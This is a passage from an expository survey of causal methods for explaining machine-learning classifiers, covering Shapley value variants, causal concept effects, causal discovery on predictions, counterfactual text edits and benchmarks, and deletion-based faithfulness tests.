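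Reddy and colleagues give the network indirect effects by adding trainable connections between its inputs that follow a known causal graph, which may be incomplete. In each round of training, they first freeze the new connections and train the rest of the network on the real inputs. For each feature that has causes, they then compute its value from those causes, and they train the whole network with a penalty for differences between computed and real values. They assume that no hidden confounder affects the variables, which rules out the two-source example unless someone has recorded the source. The method builds indirect effects into a new model and cannot find them in a network already trained without such connections, because that network has none.

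### Marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values

Shapley values can detect the dependence in the XOR example because they measure what a feature adds to every possible set of other features. Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(T) be the expected output of the model when only the features in the set T are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ].

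The difference on the right is the change in expected output when we add feature i to T. Its weight is the probability that exactly the features in T come before i when we reveal the features in random order. The scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the gap between this prediction and the average one. For two flips that came up differently, each flip gets a score of ¼. An exact calculation needs v for all 2ⁿ sets. Sarpong and Commey note that this is generally infeasible for more than about 20 features. Most software therefore uses a sample of sets.

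The formula leaves open what it means for a feature to be unknown. There are three common definitions of v(T):

- **Marginal:** E[f(x_T, X_rest)]. The other features come from their joint distribution in the data, whatever the values in T.
- **Conditional:** E[f(X) | X_T = x_T]. The other features come from cases that share the values in T.
- **Causal:** E[f(X) | do(X_T = x_T)]. The other features respond as they would in the world if someone set the features in T.

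As an example, suppose f₁ = S and the input is a dog photo with a watermark. Half of all photos show dogs, but 80% of watermarked photos do, so the definitions give different answers about what we learn from the watermark alone.

| | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v(nothing known) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(watermark) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| v(shape) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
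| Score of the watermark | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Score of the shape | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

In the conditional column, the watermark adds 0.3 when it comes first and nothing when it comes after the shape, averaging 0.15. This column therefore gives the watermark 30% of the credit, even though the classifier never uses it. The causal column matches the marginal one because the source causes both features, so printing a watermark on a photo does not change the animal.

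The causal version can also give credit to an unused feature. Suppose someone adds watermarks according to the animal, so that the shape causes the watermark, and the percentages stay the same. For f₂, which uses only the watermark, do(S = 1) now raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.8, just as conditioning on S = 1 does. The shape gets 0.15 and the watermark 0.35. These scores include the shape's indirect effect, which is not part of the model rationale.

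### Four graphs with the same data

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) proposed the causal version and compared it with the others on a linear model that ignores one of its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = βx₂. Both features have mean zero, and the expected value of X₂ given x₁ is αx₁. Four causal graphs could produce this correlation. The table gives the score of the unused feature, X₁. The score of X₂ is the prediction βx₂ minus the score of X₁.

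| Graph | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain, X₁ → X₂ | 0 | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |
| Fork, X₁ ← X₂ | 0 | ½αβx₁ | 0 |
| Confounder, X₁ ← Z → X₂ | 0 | ½αβx₁ | 0 |
| Cycle, X₁ ⇄ X₂ | 0 | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |

Neither the marginal nor the conditional score depends on the graph, so each stays the same in every row. The causal score gives X₁ credit only in rows where changing X₁ would change X₂. Heskes and colleagues prove more generally that causal and marginal values coincide if all correlations between features come from confounders, and that causal and conditional values coincide if all of them come from features influencing each other. When the features are independent, all three versions agree.

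A variant called asymmetric Shapley values reveals causes before their effects instead of averaging over all orders. In the chain, X₁ then gets the full indirect effect, αβx₁. This is useful for tracing an outcome to its root cause, but it makes the scores unstable. In the XOR example, each flip gets ¼ when the output is 1. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first flip to the second changes the asymmetric scores to 0 for the first and ½ for the second.

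Heskes and colleagues trained a model on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared its predictions for a day in October and a day in December, 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Both days were about 13 degrees. Marginal Shapley values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal Shapley values divided the credit between temperature and season, and they explained the two days differently because 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. To compute the causal values, the researchers had to specify that season comes before weather, and whether the correlations within each group of features came from confounding or mutual influence. They argue that the result is closer to how people explain events, but they leave it to future user studies to test whether it helps anyone.

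### The dispute over independent sampling

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal sampling is the right intervention for explaining a model. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers that someone enters into a program. Winter makes the air colder, but typing "winter" into one field does not alter the number in the temperature field. An intervention on some entries therefore leaves the others with their usual joint distribution, and

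E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)],

where Y is the program's output. The only causal fact needed is that the inputs cause the output.

Janzing and colleagues criticized the theory behind SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values. SHAP's developers had defined v(T) by conditional expectations and used marginal ones as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal expectations were the correct choice, and that it was a mistake to try to improve on them by estimating the conditional expectations better. In their main example, two binary features are always equal and f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For the input (1, 1), the conditional version gives x₂ a score of ¼, the same as x₁, even though f does not use x₂.

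They also tested both versions on linear models, including a set that predicted one smartphone sensor feature from three others. The marginal scores came closer to the true contributions than the conditional scores did. However, they defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the mean, which is exactly the formula for marginal Shapley values in a linear model. The experiment shows how far conditional scores can depart from this definition, but it gives no independent reason to accept it.

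The main objection to independent sampling is that it produces inputs that could never occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* attributes this objection to Frye and colleagues, who point out that the marginal version evaluates the model on "impossible data points". For example, a bike-rental model might have to predict rentals for a January day at 35 degrees. Nothing in the training data constrains that prediction, but it is still used to calculate the scores for ordinary days.

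This objection is strongest when two features always occur together. If every dog had a watermark and no cat did, the conditional version would give shape and watermark 0.25 each for both f₁ and f₂. The marginal version would correctly give all the credit to the shape for f₁ and to the watermark for f₂, but only by running them on watermarked cats and unmarked dogs, which the data do not contain. The difference between f₁ and f₂ is still worth knowing, because another website could easily supply an unmarked dog. It would have no practical consequence if physical law ruled out such inputs.

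Heskes and colleagues object to the marginal version for another reason. They accept that it describes the program, but they think that people who ask for an explanation usually also want to know about indirect causes, such as the season, which acts through temperature. The disagreement is more about how much of the world an explanation should include than about how the model works.

### Two case studies

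*True to the Model or True to the Data?* calls the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional one "observational". It argues that the choice between them depends on the application and supports this with one study in favor of each.

The first study used data from LendingClub, a website for loans between individuals. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict whether a borrower would default, then ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. Starting at the top of each ranking, they set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This follows almost directly from the design, because in a model that is linear in the log odds, a feature's marginal score is exactly the amount by which the log odds fall when that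 feature moves to its mean. A feature that the model does not use can still have a nonzero conditional score if it is correlated with features the model does use, but changing it does not affect the prediction. The study measured only the prediction, so some of these changes might lower the predicted risk without making the applicant less likely to default.

The second study used gene activity data from patients with acute myeloid leukemia. The researchers picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as their summed activity plus noise, so the true causes were known. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by average Shapley value. Here the conditional version found more of the 40 genes, no matter how many top-ranked genes were counted. A Lasso tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group,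 which may be the wrong one, and conditional scores share some of that gene's credit with the others.

The researchers achieved the same effect without conditional scores by fitting an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features. Marginal scores for this model recovered more of the true genes than marginal scores for the Lasso. The two methods worked about equally well, but estimating the conditional scores took six hours, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. Neither method identifies causes, since both assign importance to genes that are merely correlated with a causal one, but this is useful for listing candidates for laboratory tests.

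Conditional scores may also help to uncover indirect discrimination. In another example, the researchers trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it received a substantial conditional score because it correlates with the inputs. A sensitive attribute that developers deliberately left out could likewise receive a substantial score if the inputs include proxies for it. The researchers add that a simple check of correlations would also find such proxies.

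### What "interventional" refers to

The word "interventional" causes confusion because researchers intervene on different things. For Janzing and colleagues and in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, the intervention changes the inputs to a program, and "interventional Shapley values" are the marginal ones. The average causal effect of Chattopadhyay and colleagues is also interventional in this sense. Heskes and colleagues apply the do-operator to features in the world, and they chose the name "causal Shapley values" because "interventional" was already taken. All these methods explain the model's prediction. Others, including one version of the do-Shapley values of Parafita and colleagues, explain the outcome in the world.

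Readers can therefore mistake a program's interventional score for advice about the world. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) warn in *FADO* that marginal sampling matches a real intervention on the features only if no feature affects another. Even then, the score describes the effect on the prediction, not on the outcome.

### Estimating effects on the outcome

Flaxman and colleagues' own method, FADO (Feature-wise Amortized Do-Operators), estimates how features affect the outcome and involves no classifier at all. Its input is a table of features and outcomes. For each feature, scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it estimates

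τᵢ = ( E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)] ) / σ_Y,

the change in the average outcome when the feature goes from one standard deviation below its mean to one above, in units of the outcome's standard deviation σ_Y. With the correct label as the outcome, the right answer for the watermark is 0.

FADO is a neural network with 14.2 million parameters, trained on artificial data. At each of 150,000 training steps, the researchers drew random SCMs, simulated a table from each, computed the true effects by intervening in the SCM, and trained the network to predict these effects from the table. The SCMs came from eleven families, including linear models, polynomial models, random neural networks and models with hidden confounders. The trained network can predict the effects for a new table in one pass, without a causal graph. The main version handles 3 to 15 features, and a later one handles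 up to 64.

A table often fits several SCMs with different effects. Training with squared error pushes the network toward the average effect over these SCMs, weighted by how plausible each is under the training distribution. For example, if the relations are linear and the noise is Gaussian, the data are not enough to determine whether X causes Y or Y causes X, so the ideal output is a weighted average of the effects in the two cases. With non-Gaussian noise, the data can be enough to determine the direction. FADO therefore assumes that the real process resembles the SCMs in its training distribution and that the table is enough to determine the effects among those SCMs.

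Flaxman and colleagues tested it on 500 new SCMs of each type. The table shows the correlation between estimated and true effects for five features. LiNGAM is an older method that recovers causal graphs for linear models with non-Gaussian noise.

| Type of SCM | FADO | LiNGAM | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, non-Gaussian noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Linear, Gaussian noise | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
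| Polynomial | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Hidden confounder | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Mixed feature types | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

SHAP measures contributions to a prediction, so its low figures do not count against it as an explanation of a model. FADO's high figures come from the same kinds of SCM it was trained on. In smaller tests with hand-made graphs, FADO correctly gave about 0 to a feature that was an effect of the outcome, while SHAP gave it 0.52. But FADO also underestimated a direct cause by half, giving 0.66 instead of 1.33.

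FADO's results on real data were mixed. In 124 randomized trials, its estimates of the treatment's effect correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, compared with 0.96 for CausalPFN, a method designed for a single known treatment. In a physical test device with lamps and light sensors, FADO gave a passive infrared sensor a score of 0.92, although the sensor has no effect on the outcome.

The hardest test used a marketing experiment in which a retailer randomly sent customers an e-mail or nothing and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added several decoy columns, including a "leak", a noisy copy of the outcome. The correct score for the leak is 0, because changing the copy would not bring anyone to the website, but FADO gave it 1.03. The e-mail had a true effect of 0.22, and FADO estimated −0.01. Flaxman and colleagues recommend the method for ranking features rather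 than estimating effect sizes. The ranking also failed here, with the leak in first place and the e-mail below columns of pure noise.

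## The effect of a meaningful factor such as shape or background

Features such as temperature and income mean something on their own, so it makes sense to ask how a prediction changes when one of them changes. A single pixel means little on its own. For a photo of an animal, a more useful question is whether the classifier relies on the animal's shape or on the background, both of which are patterns over thousands of pixels. To measure the effect of such a pattern, we first have to decide what it means to change it.

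### Pixels, words and the properties they make up

Changing a single pixel almost never changes a prediction, although changing several thousand together may. A dark pixel in a given position can also be part of a dog's eye in one photo and a shadow in another, so its average effect over many photos doesn't correspond to anything a person would recognize. Single words have a milder version of the same problem. "Cold" is praise for a beer but a complaint about a soup, and a letter can make an applicant's experience obvious without containing the word "experience".

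A heatmap cannot separate properties that occupy the same place. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) applied SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model around one input) to a network that classifies birds. Both methods highlighted parts of the bird, but a highlighted wing could mean that the network relies on the wing's shape, pattern or size.

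A more basic difficulty, raised in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014), is that pixels make up the properties of an image rather than cause them, as atoms make up a table. Two things can be cause and effect only if they can be manipulated independently, at least to some extent, and nobody can change a visual property without changing pixels. An expression such as do(shape = dog) therefore has no meaning until someone specifies which images count as carrying it out.

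One solution is to define the property by its effects. Suppose an image is followed by some behavior T, such as a person's response to it, and two hidden coin flips determine what the image contains. The first adds a vertical bar and also makes T more likely by a route outside the image. The second adds a horizontal bar, and seeing that bar makes T more likely. Both bars predict T, but drawing a vertical bar into an image has no effect on T because it does not change the coin flip.

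Chalupka and colleagues write man(I = i) for replacing the picture with image i while leaving everything else unchanged. They group images that have the same P(T | man(I = i)), and the group is the value of the "visual cause" C. Here C records whether there is a horizontal bar. The spurious correlate S separates images within a group that predict T differently, here those with and without a vertical bar. The intervention do(C = c′) means replacing the image with one where C equals c′ and S is unchanged. This can be hard because C and S may involve the same pixels, for example if C is the average brightness and S is the presence of a certain shape. In some cases no suitable image exists.

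Sani and colleagues point out that the construction helps less when T is a classifier's prediction. Nothing outside the image affects Ŷ = f(X), so each group is the set of images with the same output. The smallest edit that moves an image into another group is a counterfactual explanation, but it does not identify the changed feature by a name such as "wing shape".

Most researchers therefore start from properties that people have already named, such as "has a watermark". Images with the same value of such a property may differ in their effect on T, an ambiguity that Chalupka and colleagues avoided by defining C so that all images with the same value of C have the same effect. So the effect of a named property can depend on how we set it. Suppose a classifier responds to white watermarks and ignores gray ones. Adding a watermark then has an effect of 1 if we add a white one, 0 if we add a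 gray one, and 0.7 on average if we pick white 70% of the time.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, make this choice explicit. In their SCM, a list of concepts, each present or absent, comes from a shared source of noise, so the concepts may be correlated in any way. A generative process g turns the concepts and some further noise into an image X. The causal concept effect of C on a classifier f is

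CaCE(C, f) = E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)],

where both averages depend on g. The process could be whatever leads to cars appearing in street photos, or a program that pastes the same picture of a car into existing photos. The two can give different effects for the same classifier.

The intervention sets C and leaves all other concepts as they were, so it measures a direct effect. Leaving the others unchanged is impossible for concepts that exclude one another, such as "indoors" and "on a beach". For f₃, the classifier that uses shape and watermark equally, the causal concept effect of the watermark is the 0.5 we found earlier by editing photos.

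If researchers control how the images come about, they can produce each one twice, with and without the concept, and average the differences in the output. For ordinary photos, the back-door formula is rarely an option, because nobody can list all the common causes of a concept and the rest of the scene. Goyal and colleagues train a generator instead, a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers z, and its decoder rebuilds the image from z, the class label and the concept label. They use it in two ways:

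- **Decoder only.** Draw z at random, generate one image with the concept and one without it from the same z and class label, and compare the classifier's outputs.
- **Encoder and decoder.** Compute z for a real photo, generate a version with the concept label flipped, and compare the outputs for the photo and the generated version.

The second way also gives an effect for a single photo. In one example, a classifier was trained on photos where 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave a face with glasses a 0.88 probability of being a woman and the generated version without glasses a probability of 0.4, so the effect of the glasses was 0.48.

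The main weakness of this approach is that the generator learns from the same data as the classifier. If bicycles nearly always appear next to cars, the generator may add a car whenever it generates a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out and propose two checks. Using the class label itself as the concept should give a large effect, and a meaningless mark added to a random half of the images should give an effect near zero. On colored digits, the first check gave 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2, and the second gave 0.003. Failing either check would suggest that the estimates are wrong, but they could still be wrong if both checks pass.

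### Concept scores that follow the correlation

Goyal and colleagues compared their estimates with the conditional difference (the formula without do) and with TCAV, a popular concept score. TCAV trains a linear classifier on the values at one layer of a network to separate images with the concept from images without it. This gives a direction in the space of those values. The TCAV score is the share of images for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for the class in question.

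In the simplest test, a network had to tell horizontal from vertical bars, and the concept was color. In another, the researchers pasted an object into photos of bathrooms and showers. They controlled how both sets of images were made, so they could calculate the concept's true effect. The percentages show how often the concept appeared in each of the two classes.

| Task | Concept in each class | True effect | Decoder estimate | Conditional difference | TCAV |
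| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the network ignores color. The conditional difference of 0.21 is almost exactly the 0.20 difference in the data, where 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal. When 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, a network with enough training data still learned to ignore color, but TCAV gave color a score of 1.0.

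TCAV scores are not on the same scale as the other measures because they give the share of images whose class score rises with a concept, regardless of how much it rises. If a concept raises every image's class score by a tiny amount, TCAV is 1 while the causal concept effect is nearly 0. The TCAV score therefore cannot distinguish a network that relies heavily on color from one that hardly uses it.

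The version with the encoder did worse than the decoder alone on these tasks. It gave 0.30 for the second row and 0.35 for the fourth, about half the true effects. On celebrity photos, with blond hair as the concept, both versions came close to the reference values, for example 0.51 and 0.59 against 0.52. But those reference values came from another image generator, StarGAN, so the test shows that the generators give similar estimates but doesn't show whether those estimates are correct.

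### Learning the factors instead of naming them

Measuring the causal concept effect requires labels for every concept of interest, and researchers can overlook the concept that matters. The method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues learns the independent factors introduced earlier without labels. The α factors change the classifier's output, and the β factors account for the remaining variation.

Its measure of influence is the information flow from α to the prediction:

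I(α → Ŷ) = Σ_α p(α) Σ_y p(y | do(α)) log [ p(y | do(α)) / Σ_α′ p(α′) p(y | do(α′)) ].

The fraction compares the distribution of predictions after setting α to one value with the average distribution over all settings. If setting α does not change the distribution, every fraction is 1 and the flow is zero. For continuous factors, integrals replace the sums. The measure can also detect joint effects. In the XOR example, the flow from either coin flip alone is zero, but the flow from both together is 1 bit.

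Here, p(y | do(α)) = p(y | α), because no arrow points into α and α shares no cause with β, so there is no back-door path from α to the prediction. Substituting this into the formula turns the denominator into p(y) and the expression into the mutual information I(α; Ŷ), which one can estimate by sampling α and β, generating inputs and running the classifier.

The method then looks for the generator g that maximizes

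I(α; Ŷ) + λ · D(p(g(α, β)), p(X)).

D measures how closely the generated inputs resemble the real data, and λ is its weight. Without D, the generator could produce inputs that change the prediction a lot but never occur in practice. To choose the number of factors, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues first fit the data with β factors only. They then convert these into α factors one at a time, raising λ to keep the fit good, until the information flow stops growing.

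In a simple case they can work out the answer exactly. Suppose the features are independent standard normal variables and the classifier answers 1 with probability σ(aᵀx), where σ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve. The generator is linear, g = w_α α + W_β β + noise, with a single α and columns of fixed length. With γ as the variance of the noise, the probability of answering 1 for a given α is

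σ( α aᵀw_α / √(1 + ‖W_βᵀa‖² + γ‖a‖²) ).

The information flow is larger when the classifier's output depends more strongly on α. The best choice is therefore to point w_α along a, the direction in which the output changes fastest, and to make every column of W_β perpendicular to a. This choice also fits the data best, so it is optimal for every λ > 0. For a classifier that requires two conditions at once, increasing the information flow conflicts with fitting the data. With a small λ, both α factors point in the same diagonal direction, and a larger λ pushes them apart.

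The researchers also applied the method to a network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s. Changing the single α factor turned one digit into the other, while the seven β factors changed features such as slant and thickness. A person still has to look at the generated images to decide what α stands for.

### When shape and watermark are correlated

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues leave correlated factors to future work, but the linear case shows the problem they cause. Suppose two features, shape and watermark, each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6, as in the two-source photos. The factors α and β must still be independent. If the generator matches the data exactly and adds no noise, then w_α w_αᵀ + w_β w_βᵀ must equal the features' covariance matrix Σ. The formula above still applies, but the best w_α is now Σa / √(aᵀΣa) instead of a multiple of a.

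| Classifier uses | One unit of α changes | One unit of β changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape only | shape by 1, watermark by 0.6 | watermark by 0.8 |
| Watermark only | shape by 0.6, watermark by 1 | shape by 0.8 |
| Both equally | shape and watermark by 0.89 each | shape by 0.45, watermark by −0.45 |

The first classifier distinguishes cats from dogs without using the watermark, but users have to look at the images for both α and β to see this. As α increases, a cat turns into a dog, a watermark fades in and the output rises, so someone who looks only at these images would naturally conclude that the classifier uses both the animal and the watermark. In the images for β, the watermark changes but the output does not.

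Measuring the influence of the watermark itself requires the do-version of the formula and a graph that includes the common cause. If the output of f₃ is read as its probability of answering "dog", the mutual information between watermark and answer is 0.53 bits, but the information flow is only 0.19 bits. The flow is smaller because the probability varies between 0.25 and 0.75 when the watermark is set, and between 0.1 and 0.9 when it is observed.

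### A causal graph from predictions alone

Sani and colleagues run the classifier on images that people have annotated with meaningful features Z and record its predictions Ŷ, without editing or generating any images. They then use a causal discovery algorithm, FCI (fast causal inference), to search for a graph over Z and Ŷ that fits the independences in these data. FCI allows for unmeasured common causes. The only background knowledge they add is that the prediction does not cause any feature of the image.

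| Connection found | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Z → Ŷ | Z is a cause of the prediction |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z is not a cause, but the two share an unmeasured cause |
| Z ○→ Ŷ | Z is a cause, or they share an unmeasured cause, or both |
| none | Z and Ŷ are independent given some set of the measured features |

An experiment with artificial images shows how independences can reveal a hidden cause. The images contained horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. Only vertical bars and circles affected the label, but circles and horizontal bars both made rectangles more likely. The researchers trained a network on 5,000 images, and it reached 81% accuracy on new ones. They then left circles out of the list of features, as an annotator might.

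Rectangles are still associated with the prediction. However, among images with the same value for vertical bars, horizontal bars are independent of the prediction, and they become dependent on it once we also hold rectangles fixed. "Rectangle" must therefore be a collider, with arrows pointing into it from both sides, so rectangles cannot be causing the prediction. FCI correctly connected rectangles to the prediction by ↔, which indicates that an important feature was missing from the list, and marked vertical bars as a possible cause.

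If only the watermark were annotated in the two-source photos, FCI would return ○→ for f₁, f₂ and f₃, because two variables are not enough to tell a cause from a correlation. If the shape were annotated too, FCI would remove the edge between the watermark and the output of f₁, because the two are independent among photos with the same shape.

On real data, the researchers repeated the search on many random resamples of each dataset and counted how often each feature came out as a cause or possible cause. For a network that sorts birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy, wing shape and wing pattern came out most often. For a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, the most frequent were atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration and effusion, all of which are relevant to the disease. These results are plausible, but there was no known answer to check them against, and the X-ray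 set had only 239 images. The method also identifies which features matter without measuring how much. It depends on good annotations and on the faithfulness assumption, that no two effects cancel exactly. Its practical advantage is that an auditor needs only a model's predictions, not access to the model.

### Counterfactuals for text

With text, language models can do the editing. Given "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", a model can write the same review with a friendly waiter, and the change in a classifier's predicted star rating estimates the effect of service. Gat and colleagues use a causal graph to decide what to tell the language model to change and what to keep fixed. Confounders of the chosen concept must stay fixed. Mediators may change if we want the total effect, but not if we want the direct effect.

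They also propose a minimum standard for explanations, order-faithfulness, which requires that a concept change ranked above another also have a larger true causal effect. They prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals meet this standard if the edited texts get the same predictions, on average, as texts from a real intervention. The proof therefore gives no guarantee for a language model whose edits are systematically off. They also prove that for any method that uses only observed data, there is a hidden confounder and a model for which the ranking is wrong.

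Generating an edit for every text is slow, so Gat and colleagues also tested matching, which can be up to 1,000 times faster. Matching searches existing texts for one that has the new value of the concept and is otherwise similar. Their own version learns to measure similarity by placing a text close to its generated counterfactuals and to texts with the same confounder values, and away from edits that changed the wrong concept.

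The comparison of methods used CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews in which people had rewritten each review to change its verdict on food, service, ambiance or noise. A method's error is the average distance, over five classifiers, between its estimate and the effect computed from the human edit.

| Method | Error with one edit or match | Error averaging ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
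| ChatGPT with a few examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random match | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated edits were clearly better than matches. However, the reference effects also came from edits, so a language model that edits as people do will score well even if a real change in the factor would have altered the text differently.

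### A benchmark with known effects

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human edits with texts generated from an SCM. Its three tasks are predicting from a job interview whether a nurse will experience violence at work, detecting a disease from a forum post, and rating applicants from a personal statement. For each task, the researchers wrote structural equations for at least eight concepts. In the interviews, for example, tenure is 0.8 times the age group plus noise, rounded and kept between 0 and 2. The language model GPT-4o then writes a text from the concept values, a persona and a template. The persona and template are treated as noise variables and keep the texts from all sounding the same.

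To obtain a reference effect, the researchers keep all the noise, set one concept to a new value and recompute everything that depends on it. If the noise in tenure is 0.05, changing a nurse's age group from the youngest (0) to the oldest (2) also changes tenure from 0 to 2. GPT-4o then writes the text again with the same persona and template, without random word choice. The reference effect is the classifier's output for the new text minus its output for the old one. The three test sets contain 3,247 such pairs of texts.

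Toker and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on five models. Five use matching and differ in how they define similarity. LEACE erases a concept from a network's internal activations and measures how the prediction changes, and ConceptSHAP computes Shapley values for concept directions like those TCAV uses. "Order" is the share of comparisons in which a method ranks two effects correctly, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

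| Method | Error, single texts | Order, single texts | Order, whole dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Matching, predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Matching, encoder without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
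| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| LEACE (disease task only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ConceptSHAP | – | – | 0.41 |

The result for edits is the reverse of the one on CEBaB. For single texts, edits ranked effects no better than guessing. Toker and colleagues think this is because edits depend on the editing model's predictions of what would change, while matched texts come from the process that produced the data.

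That explanation is plausible, but it also describes an advantage that matching has in this benchmark. GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and the candidates for matching, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did the editing. The best matching method had a further advantage when the model to explain was a DeBERTa network trained to predict the label, because its encoder is also such a network. Its error was only 0.16 in that case, compared with 0.48 when the model to explain was GPT-4o. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current language models would edit.

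The choice of instructions also made some difference. Toker and colleagues describe the instruction that lists mediators and fixes confounders as the best of four and use it in the main comparison. But in their test on the personal statements, simply asking the model to keep every other concept fixed did slightly better, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and an order score of 0.58 against 0.54.

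The benchmark also uses the term "causal concept effect" differently from Goyal and colleagues. Its reference effects are total effects, in which changing age also changes tenure. A classifier that uses tenure and ignores age would still have a large reference effect for age, so these effects do not show which features the classifier relies on.

### When an edit changes more than the concept

With all these methods, an edit may change more than the intended factor, and the classifier may be responding to the other change. Sani and colleagues describe a case in which Google's image labeling service classified a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". When someone crudely recolored the skin to light beige, the label became "monocular". This suggests that skin color affected the label, but the recoloring may also have changed the texture and outline of the hand.

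One reply is to make the edit as small as possible. Chalupka and colleagues search for the image closest to the original that has the desired effect, but they note that this does not check whether the spurious correlate has stayed the same. Another problem is that the smallest pixel change that alters a network's output may be one that no person would notice. They therefore test the edited images on the system under study and retrain on the results. In the example with the bars, this reduced the share of failed edits from about 40% to 6%.

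Side effects that vary at random matter less than those that accompany the concept every time. If one rewritten review happens to be longer and another shorter, the differences largely cancel, which may partly explain why averaging ten edits reduced the errors on CEBaB. Averaging does not help if the rewrites that make the waiter friendly are always longer. To catch such cases, Gat and colleagues train classifiers to recognize the other concepts and discard generated texts in which one of them has changed when they prepare the training data for their matching method. This works only for concepts on their list. The random-mark test of Goyal and colleagues could be adapted to catch other side effects by requesting a rewrite that leaves the concept unchanged and checking whether the prediction still changes.

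The SCM of Toker and colleagues resolves the objection by definition. Because the noise is fixed and word choice is deterministic, only the concept differs at the start, so every difference between the two texts is an effect of the concept. This includes differences that are not part of the concept itself, such as a new opening sentence that GPT-4o produces because one word in its instructions changed. Human judges rated the pairs 4.4 out of 5 for how plausibly they could come from the same person in a parallel world. They also found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the personal statements, so some reference effects there may be too small because the text never mentions the concept.

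Total effects depend on how the concepts affect one another, which even a perfect edit does not show. When several SCMs fit both the data and expert knowledge, Bjøru and colleagues propose calculating the answer under each one and reporting the range.

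## Removing parts of an input to test an explanation

Editing a property such as "rude waiter" requires knowing in advance which property to edit. Heatmaps and selected rationales instead point to part of the input, such as a patch of pixels or a few words. The usual way to test such an explanation is to keep only that part, or delete it, and see how the prediction changes. But a network can't take an image with pixels missing, so something has to replace whatever is removed, and the result depends on the replacement as well as on the removal.

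### Keeping and deleting

Let s(x) be the model's score for the class it predicts on input x, and let R be the highlighted part. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the two standard scores for text:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A good explanation should have a low sufficiency score, because the highlighted words alone should support the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score, because removing them should weaken the prediction.

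For images, researchers usually change the pixels gradually. A deletion test starts from the full image and replaces pixels with a fill value, beginning with those the heatmap ranks highest. An insertion test starts from an image made only of the fill value and restores pixels in the same order. Researchers plot the class score at each step, and a good heatmap should produce a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

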